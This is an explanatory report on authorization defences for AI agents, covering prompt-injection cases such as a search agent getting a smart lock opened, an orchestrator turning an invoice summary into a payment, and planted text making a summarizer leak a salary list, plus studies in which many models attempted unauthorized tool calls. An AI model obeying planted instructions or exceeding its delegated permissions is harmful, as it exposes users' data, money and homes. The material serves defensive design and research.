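In one version of the attack, the maker of the search agent is malicious and hides an order in the agent's standing instructions to have the front door unlocked before each search. When the resident searches for something, the search agent sends a request to unlock the door to all the other agents, and the smart-lock agent unlocks it. In another version, the search agent's standing instructions contain no such order, but a page it retrieves contains a planted instruction to make the same request.

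Giving each agent only the tools it needs is normally good practice, and here it kept the search agent from controlling the lock directly. It failed because the smart-lock agent would act on a request from any other agent. The search agent could indirectly use any tool held by an agent that accepted its requests.

Ji and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on AIOS-AutoGen, where agents broadcast their messages to one another. They then repeated it on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents send messages directly to each other, so broadcasting cannot be the only cause. These proofs of concept show that the attack is possible, but not how reliably it works.

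The resident is entitled to open her own front door, so the smart-lock agent had no more permission than its user, and there was no escalation under the permission definition. Ji and colleagues' task definition does count this as escalation, because a web search does not require an open door. Their definition also treats messages between agents as actions, so the search agent had already exceeded its task when it asked for the door to be opened. A system that blocked that message would not need to rely on the smart-lock agent's judgment.

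Adding agents can make an attack less likely to succeed, because each agent is another point where it can fail. If the summarizer passes on the recruiter's request in 4% of runs, and the mail agent follows half of the requests it gets from the summarizer, the attack succeeds in 2% of runs. If the summarizer had its own email tool and followed the request in 4% of runs, the attack would succeed twice as often. Splitting the work could still be worse overall if the mail agent skips a check on the summarizer's requests that it would apply to a stranger's email, or if the summarizer passes on requests more readily than it would act on them because it treats relaying as harmless.

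### The invoice summary that became a payment

A chain of agents can also lose a restriction that the user intended. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the first model is an orchestrator, which plans a job and assigns parts of it to other models. The user has authorized it only to summarize the invoices in an inbox, but an email leads it to send the finance model a payment request without the read-only restriction.

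The summarizing task turns into a payment at that handover. The user had authorized only reading, but the word "summarize" merely implied that limit, and no credential or rule recorded it. The finance model received a request to pay an invoice, which is routine for a finance model, and had no information showing that the original job involved no payments.

Surapani and colleagues say that context can shrink or disappear each time one agent hands work to another. The orchestrator paraphrases the user's task and passes only part of it to the next agent, which may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. At the end of the chain, the payment service has proof that a legitimate program made the request but no information about what the user asked for.

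Restoring the user's name to the request would not always be enough. If the user works in accounts and is allowed to pay invoices, the payment service could check the user's permissions and find nothing wrong, even though the user had delegated only the right to read. The service would also need to check what the user had delegated.

Adding "read only" to the orchestrator's message would also not be enough, because the finance model would receive that restriction and the request for payment in the same text and might follow either. Surapani and colleagues propose that each agent pass on narrower permissions than it received, in a form that the receiving service can verify. The payment service would then refuse a read-only credential, even if both models had followed the email.

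## Limiting the model to the caller's permissions

A narrower credential can also protect the salary list. If the service acts with the caller's permissions instead of its own, premise 1 is false, and the service cannot open the list for Ana in response to either her words or the recruiter's white line.

### Effective permissions

Effective permissions are the ones the summarizer has while it works on a particular request. Under this defence they are the intersection of three sets:

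effective permissions = S ∩ C ∩ D

As before, S is what the service account permits and C is what the caller's own permissions cover. D is what the current task allows. Ana, the caller in this example, or ordinary software sets D before the model starts. The service account can read 10,000 documents, and Ana has permission to read 600 of them, so S ∩ C contains 600 documents. If she asks about the travel policy file, D contains only that file, and the model can read one document.

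D is easier to set than T_q, the minimal set of actions in Ji and colleagues' definition, because D is only an upper limit and may include unnecessary actions. Builders who can't tell which documents are needed to answer a question can put all of them in D, which leaves Ana's request with the 600 in S ∩ C. D also limits what the summarizer can do with a document. If Ana asked only for a summary, D can leave out sharing and emailing.

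Each set excludes something the others might allow. C excludes the salary list when Ana is the caller. S can exclude documents the company wants to keep from any AI system, even when the caller may read them, as with the confidential emails in Copilot. D protects Ana's other 599 documents from an instruction planted in the travel policy.

C has to reflect what the store would actually let Ana do at that moment. Vuppala, in the Biometric Update article, calls this narrower idea "effective permissions". A person can have an approved permission and still be unable to open the file because they lack a license. Testing with a service account shows only that the service account can see the file.

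### Delegation and impersonation

The store can apply C only if it knows that Ana is the caller. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways for a program to call another service on someone's behalf. In impersonation, the program presents a credential that identifies only the person, so the service can't tell the program from the person. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the credential records that the program is acting for the person.

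Either way, the store would limit the summarizer to Ana's 600 documents. Delegation also lets the store apply rules about the summarizer itself. Suppose Ana may delete her own files, but the company doesn't want the summarizer to delete anything. Under impersonation, a deletion request from the summarizer appears to come from Ana, so the store carries it out unless whoever issued the credential already limited it to reading. Under delegation, the request identifies the summarizer as the sender, so the store can refuse it. Vuppala's design relies on the same distinction. The application can tell the assistant from an administrator, so it refuses to let the assistant change permissions.

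### Token exchange, step by step

A token in this standard is a piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to show whom it represents and what it may do. An authorization server issues the tokens. For Ana's question about the travel policy, the exchange could go like this:

1. Ana signs in, and the authorization server issues a token that names her as the subject and the summarizer as the intended recipient. A field called `may_act` can name the summarizer as a program allowed to act for her.
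2. The summarizer's software sends the authorization server two tokens. The `subject_token` represents Ana, and the `actor_token` represents the summarizer. The request also names the document store as the target and asks for permission to read.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the summarizer may act for Ana. It can use `may_act` for this decision.
4. The server issues a new token for the document store. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts for one minute.
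5. The software sends the search to the store with the new token. The store checks that the token is genuine and meant for the store, then applies Ana's permissions and any rules about the summarizer.

The new token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "aud": "document-store",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "summarizer" },
  "scope": "read"
}
```

Here `aud` (audience) is the service that should accept the token. The outer `sub` is the person the request is for, and `act` names the program acting for her. If the summarizer sends no `actor_token` in step 2, the resulting token can only allow impersonation and has no `act` field.

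Ordinary software carries out all five steps and takes Ana's identity from her session. The model never handles a token, so no text can make it request Ben's. The authorization server should also make the summarizer prove its own identity in step 2. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone who stole Ana's token could exchange it for other tokens.

If the summarizer passes work to a mail agent, the mail agent can exchange the token again. The new token names the mail agent in `act`, with the summarizer nested inside it as an earlier actor. The standard treats earlier actors as history, so the receiving service must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. Recording the orchestrator's name would therefore not have stopped the invoice payment.

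A token exchange doesn't link the new token to the old one. If the company cancels Ana's original token, the summarizer's token keeps working until it expires, unless the builders add a way to pass the cancellation on. This is a small problem when the new token lasts one minute, but would be a large one if it lasted a day.

### What the log shows

Suppose the white line in the brochure makes the summarizer search for salaries while it answers Ana's question about courses. The store's log depends on how the summarizer signed in:

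| Sign-in | Store's log entry | Salary list |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Summarizer searched for "salaries" | Returned |
| Impersonation | Ana searched for "salaries" | Withheld |
| Delegation | Summarizer, acting for Ana, searched for "salaries" | Withheld |

With impersonation, an investigator would probably conclude that Ana had been looking for her colleagues' pay. With delegation, the investigator knows that the summarizer sent the search during her session and can look into why, though the token doesn't record that a brochure prompted the search.

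Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. They also examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, a platform that runs agents under a service role. This identity belongs to the service, so the records show which role made a call but not which person it was for. According to their review, Google's and Microsoft's platforms follow the same pattern.

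Recorded names can also be ambiguous. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications let companies record actors inconsistently. The proposal, an individual's draft rather than a standard, separates three identities that systems often have to infer from one another: the registered application, the person who authorized the action, and the program that carried it out. If two of a company's assistants shared one registration, the application's identifier alone would not show which one had searched for salaries.

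### Permission for one file

The scope `read` in Ana's token covers all 600 of her documents. To limit access to one document, the token has to name the travel policy. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth standard (RFC 9396), make this possible by replacing a broad scope with structured details, such as one action on one resource. If the token allowed reading only the travel policy, the store would refuse a search for anything else, including Ana's own files.

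Someone still has to choose the file, and if the model does so after reading text an attacker planted, the attacker may control the choice. Vuppala describes a workflow in which the resource is chosen before the assistant submits a request. A hypothetical employee, Emily, asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. Her session supplies her identity, and a catalog shows only the dashboards she is allowed to know about. If two match her request, she picks one. The assistant then shows her exactly what it will submit.

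When Emily confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only action permitted, filing one request for viewing access. The permission works only once and expires if unused. If the connection fails and the agent retries, it gets the original tracking number instead of filing a second request. For riskier requests, Vuppala wants the confirmation to include something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a security device.

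This is reasonable for a change of permissions but too much work for every summary. The summarizer's builders could get D from a click. If Ana opens the travel policy and clicks "summarize", ordinary software can already identify the file. If she types a question, the builders may have to let the summarizer search all 600 documents and block only sharing and emailing.

Surapani and colleagues point out that no standard translates a task in ordinary language into structured permissions. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for those permissions, so a document store might not recognize a restriction that another company's software wrote.

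### Why a server may not forward Ana's token

When the summarizer reaches the document store through an MCP server, the current version of the protocol, released on 28 July 2026, forbids forwarding Ana's token to preserve her identity. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for that server and to use a separate token for any service behind it.

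Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that if servers accept tokens meant for other services, an attacker who gets a token from one service can use it at another. The store's log may also attribute requests to the wrong source, since it doesn't show the server that forwarded them. Token exchange avoids both problems because the server receives a new token that names the store as its audience.

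These rules don't ensure that the store applies Ana's permissions. According to Surapani and colleagues, they govern only the connection between the client and the MCP server and don't preserve the chain of people and programs behind a request. A server could accept Ana's token, then use a second token issued in its own name to search all 10,000 documents, which would make premise 1 true again. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also makes authorization optional.

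The maintainers plan to address part of this. The Model Context Protocol roadmap (2026), updated on 16 November, acknowledges that the present scheme is designed for a person with a browser who can give consent. Many callers are now agents that work for an absent user or start other agents. An agent started this way should get narrower permissions than its parent. The plans include RFC 8693 token exchange, but the working group is still forming. The maintainers are aiming to publish the next release on 30 March 2027 and say priorities may change.

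Passing identities between services can also create a confused deputy. Suppose an MCP server connects many client programs to an outside service and uses one fixed identifier for all of them. Ana approves the connection once, and the outside service stores a cookie in her browser recording her approval. An attacker registers a malicious client with the MCP server and sends Ana a link. When she clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The MCP server then sends the attacker a code that lets the attacker act as Ana. To prevent this, the protocol requires the server to ask Ana to approve each client separately.

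### Filtering before or after the search

Once the search software has identified Ana, it can either exclude passages she isn't allowed to read from the search or remove them from the results. Either way, it has to do this before the passages enter the model's input, because otherwise what Ana sees would depend on the model's output.

Suppose the search finds the ten closest results among all 10,000 documents and the software then removes those Ana isn't allowed to read. If relevance is independent of access, each result has a 600/10,000 = 6% chance of being visible to her. About 54% of her searches (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54) then return nothing, even though relevant documents she can read may be further down the list.

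The software could fetch more results, but it would need about 167 (10/0.06) to leave Ana an average of ten visible ones. She would still get fewer than ten almost half the time, and the software would have to fetch about 260 to give her a 95% chance of at least ten. The help-desk widget may read only 2% of the documents, so 82% of its top-ten searches would return nothing.

In practice, Ana mostly asks about her own work, and many of the documents she may read are about that work, so filtering afterwards would often do better than these figures suggest. It would do worse when she asks about pay, because confidential files would be the closest matches and would keep a page she may read, on pay grades in the staff handbook, out of the results.

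Filtering first avoids this. The software passes Ana's identity to the index, which compares her question only with passages from her 600 documents and returns the best ten. However, the index needs a copy of each document's access list, and that copy can go out of date, as it did when weekly indexing left Ana with access to a file for six more days.

A second check prevents the dangerous error, in which an outdated copy of the lists reveals a file that Ana has lost access to. The software first searches the passages that the copied lists allow Ana to read. It then checks the ten results against the store's current lists before giving any to the model. This takes ten checks instead of 10,000. An outdated copy might still hide a file that Ana gained access to yesterday.

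The software should also not tell Ana how many results it removed. If she searches for "redundancies" and learns that it withheld nine documents, she can guess that the company is probably planning job cuts.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 studies of models that answer from retrieved documents. It defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy permits. By this definition, the salary list could support an answer about the average salary. A search filter is stricter because it keeps the list out of Ana's requests. She could then learn the average only through a separate program.

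### Who may read a stored summary

Suppose Ben asks for a summary that combines the salary list with a department's budget, and the summarizer saves it. Four people may read the salary list and thirty may read the budget, but only three may read both. The summary should be open only to those three. Using the budget's access list could reveal salary information to 27 people who may not see it, and using the salary list's could reveal budget information to one person who may not see it.

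Saving the names of the source files with the summary is safer than saving the names of the three readers, because the store can then check both files' current access lists whenever someone opens the summary. If personnel removes one of the three from the salary file's access list, she immediately loses access to the summary too.

The service can use the same record to cache answers safely without keeping a separate copy for every caller. Before reusing an answer, it checks that the new caller may read every source behind it. If all 500 employees who ask about the travel policy pass this check, they can all get the first answer. If Ana asks Ben's question about salaries but is not allowed to read all the sources behind his answer, the service writes her a new one from documents she may read.

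The sources have to include every document in the model's input, even those the summary doesn't mention, because any of them may have influenced the text. This makes the rule stricter than necessary when a summary reveals only harmless details, such as the date of the next pay review. Someone with authority over the salary list could decide to release such a summary, but the model shouldn't make that decision.

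### Actions that the caller may not take

Limiting the service to S ∩ C, the permissions it shares with the caller, would break the usage log, because Ana isn't allowed to write to it, and the payslip kiosk, because she isn't allowed to read the payroll file.

The builders can solve this by applying the intersection only to actions the model chooses. Ordinary code writes the log under a separate account. Vuppala's workflow separates permissions similarly. The assistant can check whether Emily has access but can't grant it. A provisioning service grants it, using a credential the assistant never receives. The service takes the account and dashboard from the approved record, not from anything the assistant writes, and checks again that Emily is eligible. If she has changed jobs since she requested access, the workflow pauses for review.

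The excess permissions still exist, but they belong to small, fixed-function programs that are easier to examine than a model. Each program must still check who is allowed to receive its result, which Meta's recovery system failed to do.

### Jobs that run without a caller

Suppose the summarizer prepares a digest of new documents at six every Monday morning, when nobody is signed in. If the digest is only for Ana, the service can still act for her. Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token, which a program can use to obtain new tokens while the user is away. But a refresh token usually lasts much longer than an ordinary one, so a thief has more time to use it. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, existing servers depend on long-lived refresh tokens and on API keys that people paste in by hand, and the goal is to replace both.

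A digest for the whole company shouldn't be generated with one employee's permissions, because some recipients may not be allowed to read all of that employee's documents. The developers could give the digest job its own account, limited to documents that every recipient is allowed to read. If that leaves too little to report, they could run the job separately for each recipient, with that recipient's permissions, though this would cost more.

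Expiry times only partly solve the problem of old permissions. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can outlast its task or expire partway through it. A permission that was appropriate at the start of a job may not be fifty steps later, particularly if the user has changed the instructions.

### When the caller's own access is too broad

This defence enforces the existing access lists, so oversharing remains possible when those lists are wrong. If 50 of the 600 documents Ana can access are in folders with the wrong settings, the summarizer can still reveal them to her. But she can improperly obtain only those 50, compared with 9,450 through the shared service account.

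The defence also lets planted text use all of the caller's permissions, as in EchoLeak. D can reduce this risk. If Ana only wants to know which courses run in spring, the summarizer doesn't need the email tool, and without it the white line can't make the summarizer email her files to the recruiter. If she asks it to email the course list to her manager, D has to include sending mail, so checking the recipient's address becomes important.

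It is much harder to prevent the model from combining permitted documents to reveal a fact the caller isn't allowed to know. The three documents that together could reveal the closure of Ana's office are all in S ∩ C, and if she asked about the office's future, they are probably in D too.

Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for authorizing agents, and this was the only requirement that no family fully met. Information-flow control and provenance tokens partially met it, and the other eight families didn't meet it at all. Methods from statistical databases, such as auditing queries and adding noise to answers, don't transfer directly because an agent combines many kinds of text.

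One suggestion is to set budgets on queries. A budget would slow down someone copying the whole collection, but the three documents about Ana's office would fit within almost any budget. Another suggestion is to have a person approve sensitive conclusions, although the software would first have to recognize that a conclusion was sensitive.

Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in research on retrieval. Of 64 studies mainly about attacks, 31 concerned attacks on a system's behaviour across many queries, including attempts to extract as much of a collection as possible. Only 2 of 56 studies mainly about defences addressed these attacks. Xu and colleagues argue that defending against them requires examining queries together, not just one at a time.

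### Gaps in the standards

The other six requirements in Surapani and colleagues' review are:

- a record that connects each action to the people and programs behind it
- explicit delegation, with stated limits
- permissions that never widen when one agent passes work to another
- permissions that end when they should
- enforcement outside the model
- logs that nobody can secretly alter

Existing mechanisms do fairly well on these within one organization, though several weaken when work passes to another company. The ratings are based on 89 selected sources, so a product that nobody has written about could do better. Two authors assigned the 70 ratings independently and at first disagreed on nine.

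In one of the review's examples, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo, which gives the job to a second agent with a spending limit of $1,500. The second agent finds a flight for $847. The payment service can verify the second agent's identity and perhaps enforce a limit on the amount. But the token doesn't record how the user's permission reached the second agent, and no standard mechanism withdraws the permission if the user cancels halfway through.

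*Delegation Without Trust*, a gap analysis dated 31 August 2026, examines whether an agent can exceed the permissions it received from another agent, assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes. It considers four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injection that widens an agent's permissions, and a compromised sub-agent.

The analysis covers four common frameworks for connecting or building agents. The researchers tested LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the study's eight requirements by default, because they leave authorization to the developer. MCP fully met the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly met several others.

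They then compared nine standards and token formats against the same requirements. Three of the nine show why a builder would have to combine them. Two of these are SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and Biscuit, a token whose permissions any holder can restrict further but nobody can expand.

| Requirement | Token exchange | SPIFFE | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces permissions to a person | Yes | Partly | Yes |
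| Narrows permissions at each handover | Partly | No | Yes |
| Prevents use of a stolen token elsewhere | No | Yes | Partly |
| Uses short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Replaces keys automatically | No | Yes | No |
| Passes on cancellations promptly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Keeps a complete, tamper-evident log | Partly | No | Partly |
| Decides outside the model | No | No | Yes |

None of the nine met every requirement, and none fully met those for cancellations or logs. A builder who combined all nine would still have some work to do. The ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications, and MCP's ratings for automatic key replacement, cancellation and logging differ between their two tables. Surapani and colleagues also found no combination of standards that covers everything.

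A broker is a program that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token at each handover. In a test of 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised sub-agent with a broad shared token could carry out all 8,100 actions in the test environment. With the broker, it could carry out 1.5 on average. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the delay is no reason to leave the broker out.

The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they wrote both the broker and the insecure system they compared it with. The figure of 1.5 is just the average size of the tasks they assigned. It shows that software can enforce a narrow D once someone has specified it, but nobody in the simulation had to work out D from a sentence like Ana's. The researchers also report that the broker blocks confused deputies, but it can block only misuse that falls outside the permissions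 the agent received. If Ana's task allows the summarizer to read her files and send mail to any address, the broker would let it email one of them to the recruiter.

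## Checking each tool call against rules the model cannot change

A rule about recipients could stop the summarizer from emailing Ana's file to the recruiter. The builders can enforce such rules by placing a small program between the model and its tools that checks each call before carrying it out. This defence, called per-call authorization, makes premise 3 false. It can work even if the service keeps its shared account, as long as every call must go through the program.

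### Complete mediation

The idea predates language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which described protected subsystems, also set out the principle of complete mediation, that a system must check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Reusing the result of an earlier check is risky because permissions can change.

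The document store already checks every access, but it checks against the service account's permissions. The new program therefore has to take Ana's identity from her session, as token exchange does.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. If someone forgets to list a permission, a legitimate user gets an error and complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition lets an intruder in, perhaps without anyone noticing.

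Per-call authorization checks the arguments of each tool call. Builders may think they already have this check because they chose which tools the model can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls that choice capability gating, where "capability" means a tool, not Hardy's unforgeable reference. Builders make the choice once, before any request arrives, for example by taking the email tool away from the summarizer. Most software also checks that a call has the right format, but a call with the recruiter's address would pass because the address is well-formed.

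### What three toolkits leave to the builder

Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit examined LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects models to Stripe's payment services. All three toolkits let builders choose which tools the model can use, but by default they leave builders to add any authorization check on argument values.

In LangChain, the software looks up the tool by the name the model wrote, usually checks the format of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks to observe a call, but these cannot reliably block it. They can also require human approval, which is off by default. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model names a tool that does not exist, the software returns an error to the model and raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and uses keys with restricted scopes, but within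 those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model specifies.

In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output directing it to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. A similar demonstration worked on LlamaIndex.

The audit does not classify any of this as a software vulnerability, and it does not cover Stripe's remote server, which may have its own checks. A toolkit's developers cannot know which payout accounts belong to a given merchant, so builders will always have to supply some of the rules, but a toolkit could refuse to run a payment tool until they do.

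### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

The missing check matters more if models often write calls they shouldn't. Mellafe Zuvic reports testing 27 models with planted instructions that presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model attempted the unauthorized action. It doesn't measure successful theft, because the test environment blocked any real effect.

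The mean rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models, a ratio of about 3.2. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some flagships also had high rates. The study gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. One person wrote all the test material, and each trial was a single exchange.

Presentation also mattered in a separate set of tests, where replacing crude instructions with these plausible ones raised the rate from 0.283 to 1.000 for GLM-4.7 and from 0.027 to 0.459 for Mistral Large. A builder who tests only crude attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is safe. The results also suggest that builders who choose a cheaper model to handle many requests need an outside check more than other builders do.

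### ScopeGate, step by step

Mellafe Zuvic built such a check, called ScopeGate. It is ordinary code, with no language model involved in the decision. For each tool call, it does the following:

1. It denies the call if the tool is not in the rules.
2. It compares each restricted argument with a list of allowed values and denies the call if any value is missing from its list.
3. If the call moves money, it denies any amount that is not a finite number between zero and a set limit.
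4. If the rules require protection against repeats, it denies the call unless the application has supplied an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognize a second copy of the same request.
5. It allows the call if it has passed every check. Any error along the way counts as a denial.

Suppose Ben asks the summarizer to share the travel policy with Ana. Later, while the summarizer answers another of Ben's questions, the white line in the brochure leads it to share the salary list with the recruiter. The rules for `share_document` let Ben share any file he may read with any current employee.

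| Check | Travel policy to Ana | Salary list to the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Tool in the rules? | Yes | Yes |
| Document allowed? | Yes | Yes, because Ben may read it |
| Recipient allowed? | Yes | No |
| Amount within the limit? | Not a payment | Not reached |
| Idempotency key supplied? | Yes | Not reached |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

These lists must be Ben's. In the published procedure, ScopeGate takes only the idempotency key from the session, so other code must load Ben's lists when he signs in. If it loaded Ana's lists instead, the salary list would fail the document check as well.

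The procedure also checks each argument separately, so it can allow a harmful combination. Suppose the white line makes the summarizer share the salary list with Ana while Ben is the caller. ScopeGate allows the call because the document is on Ben's list and Ana is a current employee. The builders would need a rule about the combination, such as requiring the recipient to have permission to read the document. Similarly, a limit of $100 per refund does not prevent ten different refunds of $90.

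### What the tests of ScopeGate can show

Mellafe Zuvic tried to get past ScopeGate with 48 prepared calls. They included account names with invisible characters or lookalike letters, misspelled tool names, values of the wrong type and strange amounts. The final version allowed none of them. An earlier version had let through an amount of NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results, because it denied amounts above the limit and NaN is not above any number. The final version allows an amount only if it is within the range, which NaN is not. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is allowed.

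In another test, a language model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate denied them all. A payment assistant built on Latam-GPT attempted the unauthorized payout in every trial, and ScopeGate denied all ten attempts. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

If the tests are treated as a random sample, 0 bypasses out of 29 would be consistent with a true bypass rate of up to about 10%. But the case for ScopeGate rests mainly on its design. The attacker's account is not on the list, and no wording in a document can add it, so the tests mostly look for mistakes in the code, like the one with NaN. The ten legitimate calls are weaker evidence. They would be consistent with a wrongful denial rate of up to about 26%, and the rate in a real company would depend on how complete its rules were.

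### Why the rules must not come from the model

The check works only if the text that corrupts a call cannot also corrupt the rules. Suppose the summarizer compiled its own list of approved recipients from the documents it read. The brochure contains the recruiter's address, so the address could end up on the list, and the check would then approve the email. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires every part of the policy, even when written in advance, to come from people or systems the operator controls and never from a model's output. The rules must also stay fixed throughout a conversation.

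The last requirement can leave permissions out of date. If personnel removes Ben's access to a file during a long conversation, a fixed list would still allow him to share it. It would be safer to fix only the rule ("a file that Ben may read") and have ordinary code look up his current permissions in the store for each call.

### A valid signature on a bad approval

Some systems use a signed token as proof that another part of the system approved an action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, from September 2026, tested whether such a token is enough. Its test pipeline had four agents: a Supervisor assigned tasks, a Researcher gathered information, a Validator approved or rejected each action, and an Executor carried out approved actions on a database of email records. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

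In one attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a compromised program that approved everything and had the secret key for signing approvals. With no checks at the Executor, every unsafe action went ahead. After the researchers made the Executor require a signed token tied to the task and look up the action in a separate policy, no unsafe action went ahead, although the Validator still approved all of them.

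They next removed one check at a time. The token alone gave the same results as no defence, because the attacker could sign valid tokens, while the policy alone gave the same results as both checks together. A signature shows who approved an action, but not whether the rules permit it. A signed message from the summarizer would prove to the mail system that the request to send the salary list came from the summarizer, but not that the summarizer was allowed to send it.

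Tokens may still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the study did not test this. The comparison used only one run of the 60 tasks. The first version of the policy came from the same labels the researchers used to score the results, so it was almost certain to score well. They repeated the main test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and got the same result, but the same group wrote both the list and the labels.

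In a second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval. No unsafe action went ahead, even without the checks, but the forgery led the Validator to block 49.1% of legitimate tasks. Adding the token and policy could not fix this because they can only block actions. Removing the forged claim before the Validator read it cut wrongful blocking to 7.4%.

### Who writes the rules

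Someone has to turn a company's intentions into rules that a program can apply. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their coding agents. Of 1,127 instructions whose effects software could observe, only 26.4% contained everything needed for a rule. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" omits the command that runs the tests. A company that wants to keep personnel files from leaving the company must likewise specify which files those are and which addresses count as outside.

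Language models can do much of this work cheaply. A model translated 607 of the instructions into rules at $0.028 each, compared with an estimated $11 each for an engineer. All the rules compiled, but they could still be wrong. In a separate test, another model wrote rules for 38 of the instructions. Some were too narrow and missed violations, while others were so broad that they blocked legitimate actions.

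*AutoCedar* (2026) warns that a generated policy can read correctly and still grant access that nobody approved. Its method turns the requirements into a precise target that people review. A model then writes the policy while a separate program checks it against the target. The policies matched a reference policy in 178 of 200 cases (89.0%), compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. On a different set of 372 policies, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) produced correct rules for 50.3%, up from 15.3% with a single prompt. Even at 89%, about 11 policies in 100 would be wrong, and a company without reference policies would not know which.

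*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to draft rules from tool descriptions, past attacks and examples of ordinary tasks. A solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, looked for cases where the rules would break a stated safety requirement, and administrators reviewed the result. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on a test with changing tasks, the share of attacked runs in which attackers achieved their goal fell from 8.6% to 0.7%. Without attacks, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. With rules developed for a different set of tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the ordinary tasks. A company that adds tools or takes on new kinds of work would therefore have to keep updating its rules.

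ActGov still relies on a model to classify some facts about each call, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary code then makes the decision, but a wrong classification can lead to a wrong decision.

Another approach is to write new rules for each request. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a model writes the rules from only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, before the agent reads anything else. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the rules might allow one payment, to the recipient named in that file. Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules. If the agent needs a step that the rules left out, a separate model can review it and grant permission. In tests with Qwen3-max, the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal fell from 21.2% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2.0 percentage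 points. In the timed runs, the agent took 1.63 times as long.

Both systems break Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no policy may come from a model. The rule may be stricter than necessary for planted text, since a model that never sees the brochure cannot be misled by it. But both systems also trust the user's request, so if Ana asks for the salary list, rules based on her request would allow a search for it. Such rules can narrow what the summarizer does for her, but the document store must determine what she may access.

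### What a check on calls cannot see

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that where a check runs determines which operations it can observe and block. Suppose the summarizer's builders let the model write and run scripts. A check on tool calls might receive only a request to run `report.py`, even though the script sends documents to the recruiter. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 114 violations by coding agents, many of them hidden in scripts or other files. Three checks on prompts or tool calls detected 34–40% of the violations. A check inside the operating system, which monitors what each program does, detected 77.2%. The researchers chose indirect violations to expose this weakness, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

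Even without scripts, the summarizer's searches are hard to check because the argument in `search_documents(query: "salaries")` is free text. A list of allowed values doesn't work for free text, so the program has to filter the results by Ana's permissions instead. The model's answer to Ana then goes unchecked because it is not a tool call. EchoLeak exploited this by placing data in the web address of an image in Copilot's answer.

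A series of permitted calls can also have a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, and the file name looks harmless. To catch this, the check would need a record of what went into the file, which is a form of provenance tracking.

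### Approval by a person

When no rule can settle a case, the software can refer it to a person. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026) describes a survey that recommends letting the model only draft changes. A gate that the model cannot influence then applies the rules to each draft and requires human approval if the change could cause widespread damage.

Asking people to approve tool calls helps only if they consider each request carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate among users of Claude Code, a coding agent. Most requests may be harmless, so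 the high rate doesn't necessarily show carelessness, but it does mean that users get little practice at refusing.

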